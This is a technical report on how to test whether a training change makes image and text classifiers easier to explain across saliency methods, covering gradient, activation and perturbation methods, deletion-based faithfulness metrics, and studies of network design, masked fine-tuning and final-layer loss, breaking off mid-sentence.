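# Testing whether a training change improves explanations across saliency methods

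## What it means for a training change to improve explanations

A saliency method, also called an attribution method or explainer, scores each part of a model's input by its importance to the model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels or patches, and the scores usually appear as a heat map, a copy of the image with bright colour where the score is high. People use heat maps to check whether a classifier bases its correct answers on sensible evidence.

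Most research in the area looks for better ways to explain a given model. A smaller body of work changes the model instead, for instance with a different loss (the quantity that training minimises), an added penalty, altered training images or an extra layer. If the heat maps then score better, the model may have become easier to explain. But the gain may also depend on a peculiarity of one saliency method, or the score may have improved for a reason that has little to do with explanation. Telling these cases apart requires more than one saliency method and some idea of how the methods differ.

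### One image, one classifier

A neural network that classifies photographs receives each photograph as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour value of each pixel. It computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits to probabilities. In the example used here, the photograph shows a horse, and $f(x)$ is the logit for the horse class.

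The oldest of the methods here is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ gives the importance of pixel value $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular photograph a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

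$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues make a map from a single backward pass through the network by taking the gradient's absolute value and keeping the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would move the horse logit a lot.

How far the logit would move is not the same as how much a pixel contributed to it. Input times gradient is a step towards the latter:

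$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate can be badly wrong where the function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so both formulas above give $x$ no importance there.

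Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, often a black picture) to the real one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline $x'$.

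### Method families

The plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients all use the same signal, the gradient of the output with respect to the input. In this report, a method family is a group of saliency methods that use the same signal.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also belongs with the input gradients. It distributes the logit backward layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, so that the pixel scores sum to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in networks with piecewise-linear units, the basic rule is equivalent to input times gradient if the bias terms are included when calculating the shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists the same equivalence for bias-free networks with ReLU units (the $\max(0, \cdot)$ of the example above).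 Other LRP rules need not match input times gradient.

Grad-CAM builds its map from layer activations. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces small grids, or feature maps $A^k$, that record where various patterns occur in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the class logit with respect to it, add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero: $\max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used. The usual classifications separate Grad-CAM from the input-gradient methods because it uses gradients only to weight the activations.

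LIME is a perturbation method and needs no access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cut the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random subsets of them, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple linear model to the results, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily. Each patch's score is its weight in the linear model.

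Attention rollout works only on transformers, networks in which each layer mixes information between patches (or words) according to matrices of attention weights. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average the matrices within each layer, average the result equally with the identity matrix to account for the connections that carry each patch forward unmixed, and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates what information reaches the classifier regardless of which logit is highest, while Grad-CAM is specific to a class. Rollout therefore produces a single map for a photograph of a horse and rider rather than separate maps for the two classes.

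Families of saliency methods can disagree substantially about the same model. In a small transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema found a rank correlation of 0.54 between final-layer rollout and input gradients, where 1 would mean the same ordering of words. The correlation was 0.13 in a sentiment classifier. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to choices built into the methods, such as the baseline, the kind of perturbation or the rule for passing scores back, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. Whether a training change appears to improve explanations therefore depends on the assumptions of the method used to test it.

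### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two things people may mean by a good explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. For a heat map, this means how well it reflects what the output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

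*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of model built on Fisher vectors, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses well. LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider. Maps for the Fisher vector model highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a watermark-like source tag that nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the maps against the models' behaviour. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's horse score dropped sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its classification from car to horse.

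The ugly map of a watermark was thus the faithful one. If a saliency method drew a neat outline of the horse for both models, most viewers would prefer it. The outline would be about right for the neural network, but it would be false for the Fisher vector model and would hide the fault that the ugly map exposed. Since the same picture can be faithful to one model and unfaithful to another, nobody can judge its faithfulness just by looking at it.

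Jacovi and Goldberg draw the same conclusion for evaluation. Human ratings measure plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human labels of the right evidence have the same problem, since they record what the model *should* use. The alternative is to test a heat map as a claim about what the model used, for example by erasing the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the decision changes. These tests are still only proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the decision process cannot be observed directly and each proxy rests on its own assumptions.

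### Kinds of metric

The experiments on training changes mostly use four kinds of score:

- Localisation is the share of positive importance that falls inside the region of the object. A cruder version, the pointing game, counts only whether the single brightest point lands on it.
- Deletion tests remove pixels in order of their scores and track the output, which should change a lot when the top-ranked pixels go and little when the bottom-ranked ones do.
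- Sparsity is how far the importance concentrates on a few pixels, for which the usual measure is the Gini index, familiar from statistics on income inequality.
- Stability is how little the map changes when the input, or the output, changes slightly.

Only deletion tests the map against the model's behaviour. A procedure that highlighted the same single pixel in every photograph would be perfectly sparse and stable, but worthless. Localisation is more relevant, but it depends on human-drawn boxes, so a map that correctly showed the model relying on the watermark would score close to zero. Context can also be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a cabbage butterfly for which the surrounding leaf received some of the importance.

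One variant tiles photographs of different classes into a grid and measures the share of importance that falls in the correct tile. Importance on the leaf then counts as correct, because the leaf is in the butterfly's tile. But importance on the watermark in the horse's tile also counts, so a model that relies on watermarks could get a perfect score.

### The methods-by-models table

In the basic experiment, researchers train two models that differ in one training choice and run several saliency methods on both, using the same images. They score every map and report the average scores in a table with a row for each method and a column for each model.

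Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, come close to the ideal. They freeze a network, train only a final classification layer in two ways, and compare ten saliency methods across several kinds of network. The choice of loss for that one layer markedly changed the heat maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, train three versions of each network with all other settings identical. They score only images that all three classify correctly, so that a more accurate model doesn't get a different mix of images to explain. However, their table covers only two methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, both from the input-gradient family.

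The figures below are invented localisation scores, in per cent, for a baseline and three retrained models. Model B's training penalised Grad-CAM maps that strayed off the object, while the training of models A and C used no saliency method.

| Saliency method (invented data) | Family | Baseline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | input gradients | 40 | 51 | 41 | 58 |
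| Integrated gradients | input gradients | 44 | 56 | 43 | 61 |
| Grad-CAM | layer activations | 55 | 66 | 78 | 54 |
| LIME | input perturbations | 48 | 59 | 47 | 49 |

Model A improves in every row. This improvement is explanation-agnostic, meaning it appears across different kinds of saliency method, including ones the training did not use.

Model B has the largest single gain in the table but the weakest evidence that its explanations improved. The gain is in Grad-CAM, which the training directly rewarded. Scores barely changed on the other three methods, which are held out, meaning they are used to evaluate the training change but played no part in it. The network most likely learned to produce tidy Grad-CAM maps while depending on much the same pixels as before.

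For model C, scores improved for both input-gradient methods and stayed the same for the rest. The network's gradients have changed, perhaps for the better, and this may help people who use integrated gradients. But the two methods share a signal, so their gains are weaker evidence than gains in two methods with separate signals would be. When LIME greys out patches of the image, model C responds much as the baseline did.

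Results in real tables are less uniform. In the experiment by Gairola and colleagues, most methods improved, but input times gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on networks with a special architecture. A training change can also improve one metric and worsen another. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed images, made maps sparser but less stable relative to the network's output.

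### Why a score can rise

Even with a column like model A's, we can't tell from the scores alone why they rose. At least four things can raise a score, and some are more valuable than others.

The model may now rely on different features. A Fisher vector classifier retrained on horse pictures without source tags has to use other evidence. If it uses the horse itself, the maps move onto the horse because the classification now depends on it. This change in behaviour should be visible without a heat map, since pasting a tag onto a picture of a car should no longer make the classifier label it a horse.

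Alternatively, a training change may leave the model relying on the same features but make them easier to read off. For example, suppose we replace the one-input network from earlier with $g(x) = x/2$. Both functions give 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, and both depend only on $x$. At $x = 2$ the plain gradient rises from 0 to one half, while integrated gradients gives a score of 1 in both cases. In a real photograph, thousands of irrelevant pixels have small non-zero gradients, so a zero on the decisive pixel leaves a map full of noise. Making the function more linear could therefore improve the map a great deal. That is a gain in explainability, but only for methods that had trouble before, and it does not make the model's evidence any better.

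Training can also change a network's internal weights without changing its predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this in 2017. A network often has more parameters than its task requires, so training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and LRP can then give different maps for models that behave identically. In a related example, Gairola and colleagues constructed two final layers that yield the same class probabilities for every image. The LRP maps scored 65.7% on grid localisation with one layer and 11.9% with the other. LIME explanations based on the probabilities would not have differed between the two beyond sampling noise. Including a row for a method that uses only inputs and outputs is an easy safeguard against this kind of gain.

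Finally, the metric may change for reasons other than the map, most obviously because the network's confidence changed. Suppose that deleting the tenth of the pixels that are brightest in the heat map lowers the horse logit from 4 to 1. Doubling all the network's logits would make it more confident, but it would still pick the same class for every image, and the heat map would rank the pixels in the same order. The logit would then fall from 8 to 2, so a deletion test that reports the raw drop would double its score from 3 to 6. Dividing the drop by the starting logit would fix this particular case.

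Unfamiliar images are harder to correct for. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that an image with parts removed may lower the network's output only because the network wasn't trained on any such images. Some training methods do include them. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, blanked out random parts of their training images. If a deletion test compares a network trained this way with one that wasn't, the result may reflect their different exposure to such images as much as the quality of their saliency maps.

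## Scoring heat maps from different models: the study of network design

Researchers mostly use deletion tests to rank saliency methods on a single network, testing every method with the same kind of damaged image. Comparing two networks is harder because they may react differently to the damage itself. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a deletion test for comparing networks and used it to find which design features make a network's heat maps more accurate.

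### Why the ordinary deletion test can't compare models

An ordinary deletion test plots the network's output against the share of pixels removed. The curve depends on both the heat map and how the network responds to images with missing pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Yet networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the evidence was still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like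 these.

Removing parts of an image changes some networks' predictions more than others'. In an experiment in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly as random patches of small photographs were removed, while a small vision transformer kept its predictions even with large parts of the image gone. The patches were random, so heat maps did not cause the difference. A deletion test could easily give these two networks different scores for equally good maps.

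The same thing happens with text. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of similar design, as detectors of toxic comments. They masked words in order of their integrated-gradients score until the predicted class changed, and scored a model higher the fewer words this took. The two models classified comments about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT scored 30.4 on the masking test and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa's predicted class never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

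Crothers and colleagues disagree with earlier researchers who took scores like these as a sign that RoBERTa is less interpretable. About 91% of the comments were inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic, so the model's prediction arguably should not change.

Confidence causes a separate problem, as the earlier example with doubled logits showed. One workaround is to test each network only on the 250 images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence. Hesse and colleagues object that those images may not represent the rest.

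### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. They compute a heat map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. If the replaced pixels were the important ones, even networks trained on the altered images should do badly.

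A test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. Without retraining, removing the useless features still hurt accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

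On real photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better after retraining than a random ranking of pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heat maps. This is a serious drawback when comparing two particular models. Each saliency method also needs its own set of retrained networks, so the rows of a methods-by-models table would describe different models.

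The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good heat map marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The retrained network can then answer from the position of the hole alone, so its accuracy stays high and the good heat map gets a bad score.

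They describe this leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask that marks the deleted pixels and $x'$ the damaged image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The last term is the information the mask would add to the damaged image. If all the deleted pixels have one flat colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is close to zero and barely offsets the information leaked by the mask's shape.

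The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. The leak also makes the test's ranking of methods depend on the order in which pixels are removed. A smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the order was reversed. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01.

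To fix this, they filled each hole with a slightly noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, which made the mask harder to detect. The correlation between the two orders then rose to 0.61. Retraining no longer changed the rankings much, so they dropped it. This is a much better way to rank saliency methods on one network. However, it still measures the network's accuracy on damaged images, which varies between networks for reasons unrelated to their heat maps.

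Masks leak the class because they follow the content of the image, so random masks avoid this problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant of ROAR, called Eval-X, that trains a network on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. Hesse and colleagues also use random masks but damage each image far less.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Their test divides every image into a grid of 16 patches and proceeds as follows:

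1. Fine-tune each network on ImageNet for 30 further passes through the data, with one random patch blanked out in half of the images.
2. Take a test photograph and record the logit for its class. Then blank out each patch in turn, restoring the others, and record how far the logit drops.
3. Compute a heat map for the intact photograph and add up the scores within each patch.
4. Rank the 16 patches by logit drop and by summed importance, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

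The score is the average correlation over all test photographs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big( (a_{n,1}, \dots, a_{n,16}),\ (d_{n,1}, \dots, d_{n,16}) \big)$$

Here $a_{n,m}$ is the summed importance of patch $m$ in photograph $n$, $d_{n,m}$ is the logit drop when that patch is missing, and $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

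Fine-tuning makes the damage familiar to the network by training it on many photographs, each with one patch missing, that together cover every possible position. The patch is chosen at random, so the choice gives no information about the class. The same fine-tuned network can be used for every saliency method.

A smaller example with four patches shows the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph shows a horse under a clear sky, with a source tag in the grass at the lower left. The horse logit for the intact picture is 9.0.

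| Patch (invented data) | Logit without it | Drop | Rank by drop | Summed importance | Rank by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Body | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Grass and tag | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Sky | 9.2 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |

The heat map has the body and the grass the wrong way round. With $n$ patches and a rank difference of $\delta_m$ for patch $m$, the correlation is

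$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m \delta_m^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

If the network became more confident and all its logits doubled, the drops would be 8.0, 5.0, 1.0 and −0.4. The ranks would not change, and the score would still be 0.8.

Another network might rely on the tag, with drops of 4.0 for the region containing the grass and tag, 1.0 for the head, 0.5 for the body and −0.2 for the sky. If its heat map is a neat picture of a horse that ranks the head first, the body second, the sky third and the grass and tag last, the squared rank differences add up to 12 and the correlation is −0.2. The score therefore penalises an attractive map that fails to show what the network depends on.

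One limitation of the test is that it uses the logit of a single class, which can change without affecting any predicted probabilities if every class's logit shifts by the same amount.

### Checks and limits

Fine-tuning changed most networks' accuracy on intact images very little, which suggests it did not damage them. The ResNet-50 went from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images without their most damaging patch, its accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, as expected if the network had got used to missing patches. Its probabilities for the correct class differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between two different architectures, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. BagNet-33 had the largest change in accuracy on intact images, a gain of more than four percentage points, so its score applies to a noticeably altered model.

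The results also change little under different settings. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 with five random seeds and ranked the saliency methods each time. The rankings had a correlation of at least 0.996. Filling the missing patch with random noise instead of zeros gave a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking, and filling it with a blurred image gave 0.96. Changing the number of patches affected the ranking a little more, with correlations of 0.93 between 4 and 16 patches and 0.90 between 16 and 64.

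These checks concern the order of saliency methods on one ResNet-50 and are weaker evidence about the order of networks. The seeds varied only the fine-tuning, which always began from pre-trained weights. The comparisons between designs use one fine-tuned network per design, so they can't show how much a design's score would vary if it were retrained from scratch.

The patches are coarse, and the score doesn't depend on where the importance falls within a patch. A finer grid doesn't help much, because with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

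The test also removes only one patch at a time. If a horse's head and its body are each enough for the classification, removing either one may barely change the logit, even though the network depends on having at least one of them. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification, arguing that any explanation simplifies the model and that nobody can say exactly how simple it should be.

Another limit of the score is that patches may be harder to rank for some networks than for others. Hesse and colleagues are right that the score can only improve if a method ranks the patches better, but it may do so because the task has become easier. Spearman's correlation treats all neighbouring ranks alike, so swapping two patches that hardly matter lowers the score as much as swapping the head and the body. If a network spreads its evidence over the whole image, many patches will have nearly equal drops,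 and its maps can score low without being misleading in any way that a user would care about.

### Scores for a standard network

The table gives the scores of six methods on the ResNet-50, with and without fine-tuning. RISE, a perturbation method, repeatedly covers random parts of the image and credits the parts that were visible when the output was high.

| Saliency method | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
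|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input times gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The best method that works on any network reaches about 0.25, which is closer to no relationship than to full agreement. Grad-CAM leads clearly when images with missing patches are unfamiliar to the network, but loses its lead after fine-tuning. So unfamiliar images can favour one method family, and they could distort a table comparing networks in the same way.

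Two networks with built-in explanations did better. B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314 and BagNet-33 scored 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies an image by combining evidence from many small windows, each 33 pixels wide, without using their arrangement. Removing a patch therefore takes away little more than that patch's own contribution. This suits a single-deletion test, which treats patches as if they acted independently. The high score is an advantage for people who want to know what each patch contributed, but it comes partly from this match between the network and the test. BagNet-33 and B-cos were also each scored only on their own kind of map. Their scores are evidence that a network and an explanation designed together can work well, but not that either network improves explanations across saliency methods.

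### Depth, width, normalisation and bias

Hesse and colleagues then varied the design of the ResNet and scored a range of saliency methods on each version.

| Change in design | Effect on the score | ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove batch normalisation | Higher for all methods examined | 76.92% → 75.14% |
| Then remove the bias terms too | Higher again for almost all | 75.14% → 73.28% |
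| Widen the layers | Lower for almost all | 76.92% → 78.47% |
| Increase depth from 18 to 50, 101 and 152 layers | Lower with increasing depth | 70.55% → 76.92% → 77.90% → 78.78% |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over many images. Removing it improved every method, which was the clearest result. Hesse and colleagues are not sure why. Batch normalisation also adds constants to the signals, so the gain may come from removing either those constants or the rescaling.

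The bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each unit regardless of the input, have a better explanation. In a network of ReLU units without bias terms, doubling every input value doubles the logit, so the gradient stays the same along the straight line from an all-zero image to the photograph. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line, so with an all-zero baseline it gives the same map as input times gradient. Input times gradient uses only the gradient at the end of the line, which is one of its main weaknesses, but this makes no difference in a network without bias terms.

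The effects of depth, normalisation and bias were similar in VGG networks, an older family of convolutional networks, so they are not specific to the ResNet. Hesse and colleagues also found that, for both architectures, almost every method scored lower on the same network when they computed the heat map from the final probability instead of the logit.

Differences between architectures were larger. Most methods scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. *DECAF* (You, 2026) used the single-deletion score to test a new perturbation method and found the same order. Integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline scored 0.49 on VGG-16, 0.25 on ResNet-50 and 0.14 on ViT-B/16.

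The network design study's results also suggest that the gap between architectures partly reflects how often their patches count against the class, and not only the quality of the heat maps. As a reference, the study scored a list of the true logit changes from removing each patch, with the plus and minus signs dropped. This list scored 0.67 on VGG-16 but only 0.06 on the transformer. If removing a patch always lowered the logit, the signs would not matter and the list would score 1. On the transformer, then, removing a patch must often *raise* the logit. A method that produces only positive scores, such as Grad-CAM, could therefore find all the influential patches in the transformer and still score badly.

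The test also favours some saliency methods over others. A method that blanked out each patch and reported the logit drop would score 1 on every network, and no training change could improve on that. KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by deleting many combinations of patches, is closer to this method than most. It had the highest average score in You's ImageNet comparison, 0.447. In You's FunnyBirds comparison, which used artificial bird pictures and a different kind of removal, it scored 0.299 and was not the best.

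Across all the networks, Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to have lower scores, even when they took only the best saliency method for each network. They regard this as the first large-scale confirmation of the often-mentioned trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Making a network deeper lowered the score more, relative to the accuracy gained, than making it wider. But the link between accuracy and score comes from a small number of networks, several of them closely related. More accurate networks may also simply rely less on any single patch, which would make the patches harder to rank.

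### When most methods improve

Hesse and colleagues consider a design better if the score rises for most saliency methods. They acknowledge that this criterion is imprecise because they tested only some of the existing methods, but they argue that the trends are clear enough that the imprecision doesn't matter.

A majority vote across methods is more demanding than relying on one method, but its outcome depends on which methods are included. The study of network design scored 19 general-purpose methods on the ResNet-50. Twelve use input gradients, and five of those are the absolute values of others on the list. Another five are Grad-CAM or close relatives, and two are versions of RISE. A majority of 19 is ten, so the input-gradient methods alone could decide a vote over the full list. The invented model C from earlier, whose gradients changed while Grad-CAM and LIME stayed the same, would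 count as an improvement in such a vote.

Design changes can also make methods more alike. In the ReLU network without bias terms, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and input times gradient produce the same heat map, but they would still count as two votes.

A majority count also ignores the size of the changes. If ten weak methods gain 0.01 each and the best one loses 0.10, the network counts as better, even though anyone who uses the best method gets worse heat maps. Reporting a separate count for each method family and the change in the best method's score would be more informative.

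The result for batch normalisation doesn't depend on the majority rule, because all the methods agreed. The results for width and bias terms are nearly as consistent. The rule would matter much more for a training change that helped 11 methods and hurt eight.

### Masked fine-tuning for language models

Most text classifiers aren't trained on texts with missing words, just as most image classifiers aren't trained on images with missing patches. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) address this much as Hesse and colleagues do, but they remove more of the input. They fine-tune RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts are intact. In each of the other texts, they mask a random share of the words, from none to all.

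To test a saliency method, the study masks the highest-scoring tenth of the words, rescores the rest, masks another tenth, and continues until every word is masked. The method counts as faithful if the model's performance falls faster than it does with random masking. The test measures task performance, so a model can't score better merely by becoming more confident.

The new fine-tuning did not reduce average performance on intact text over 16 datasets, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On completely masked text, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class. Models fine-tuned on masked text matched that rule, which is about the best possible without seeing the words. In a statistical test, masked texts were consistently in-distribution for the model only after the new fine-tuning.

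A score of 0 means no better than random masking, and 100 means that performance falls immediately to its level on fully masked text. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the plain gradient scored 40, integrated gradients 106, and a method that masks one word at a time and records the effect 171. Input times gradient scored −12, worse than random. Scores above 100 are possible because a method that separates words for and against the answer can push the model towards the opposite answer. Methods that mask words have an advantage because the fine-tuning makes the model familiar with masking. Any training change that uses masking overlaps in the same way with a test that uses masking.

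Madsen and colleagues claim that their fine-tuning makes the explanations themselves more faithful, but their evidence is limited. The plain gradient scored 40 on their test and 26 on a version of ROAR, but these are different tests on different models. They did not compare their model with an ordinary fine-tuned one, because the test isn't valid for a model that has never seen masked text.

Hesse and colleagues face the same difficulty. When Grad-CAM's score falls from 0.342 to 0.236 after fine-tuning, either the heat maps have become worse or the first score was too high. The results of both studies describe the fine-tuned models, and they apply to the originals only if fine-tuning changed little else. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which also fine-tunes models to handle deletion and covers several types of data, depends on a similar assumption.

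Familiar masks don't solve every problem with comparing text models either. An inoffensive comment stays inoffensive when its words are removed, so a toxicity detector may be right to keep its answer. Deletion can also change how a model splits up its input. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) gives an example from models that read DNA. HyenaDNA reads one letter at a time, so replacing letters with a placeholder doesn't change the number of units. DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer units, which the placeholders break up. With 20 to 50 letters replaced, it reads 1.28 to 1.67 times as many units. HyenaDNA's deletion curve therefore shows the effect of missing evidence, while DNABERT-2's also includes the effect of splitting the input differently.

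### Deletion settings in a breast MRI classifier

The deletion method can matter more than the saliency method, even on a single model. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in order of importance in four ways. In three of them, they replaced the patch with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan. In the fourth, attention masking, they left the scan unchanged and blocked the patch from the transformer's attention calculations. The numbers are the area under the confidence curve, and a lower number means that confidence fell faster.

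| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout, a class-specific version of attention rollout, is narrowly ahead with black patches. Grad-CAM is ahead with white patches and with the darkest value, and the two tie with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods depends on the setting, but the differences between these two are well within the margins of error. The setting has a much clearer effect on the gap between good and random rankings. With black patches, all the methods look about as good as random removal, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse. With attention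 masking, the same HiResCAM maps are clearly better than random.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without creating an unnatural scan. But it only works on transformers, so it can't be used to compare them with convolutional networks. The study is also small, with 116 test scans, and its classifier was right 57% of the time.

A map's score also depends on whether the map is specific to one class. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 with attention masking, but 0.475 when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes, which is close to the 0.512 for random removal. Ordinary attention rollout is never class-specific, so it is at a disadvantage on a test that tracks confidence in one class.

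The random removal row is the most informative for comparisons between models. Its figures range from 0.355 to 0.512 for a single classifier, and no heat map contributed to them. This classifier responds differently to black patches than to attention masking. If two classifiers differed that much in their response to black patches, their deletion scores could differ by more than those of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do in any column of the table.

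## Changing the loss of the final layer

Networks of different depth or width learn different features, so a comparison between them can't isolate what makes a heat map better. Gairola and colleagues kept the features the same by freezing each network and training only a new final layer, once with each of two standard losses. Most saliency methods localised objects better with one loss than with the other. A property of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, may explain the difference.

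### One backbone, two losses

An image classifier usually has two parts. The backbone turns a photograph into a list of features $z$, and the final layer turns the features into logits. In the simplest case, the final layer has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the logit is $f_k = w_k \cdot z$. In the networks that Gairola and colleagues studied, this layer holds less than 10% of the parameters.

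Some of their backbones were trained on labelled photographs. Others were trained with CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions, or with MoCo v2, BYOL or DINO, which learn from photographs without labels.

The first loss, cross-entropy, converts the logits to probabilities with softmax and penalises a low probability for the true class $t$:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_t, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

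The second, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts each logit on its own with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$:

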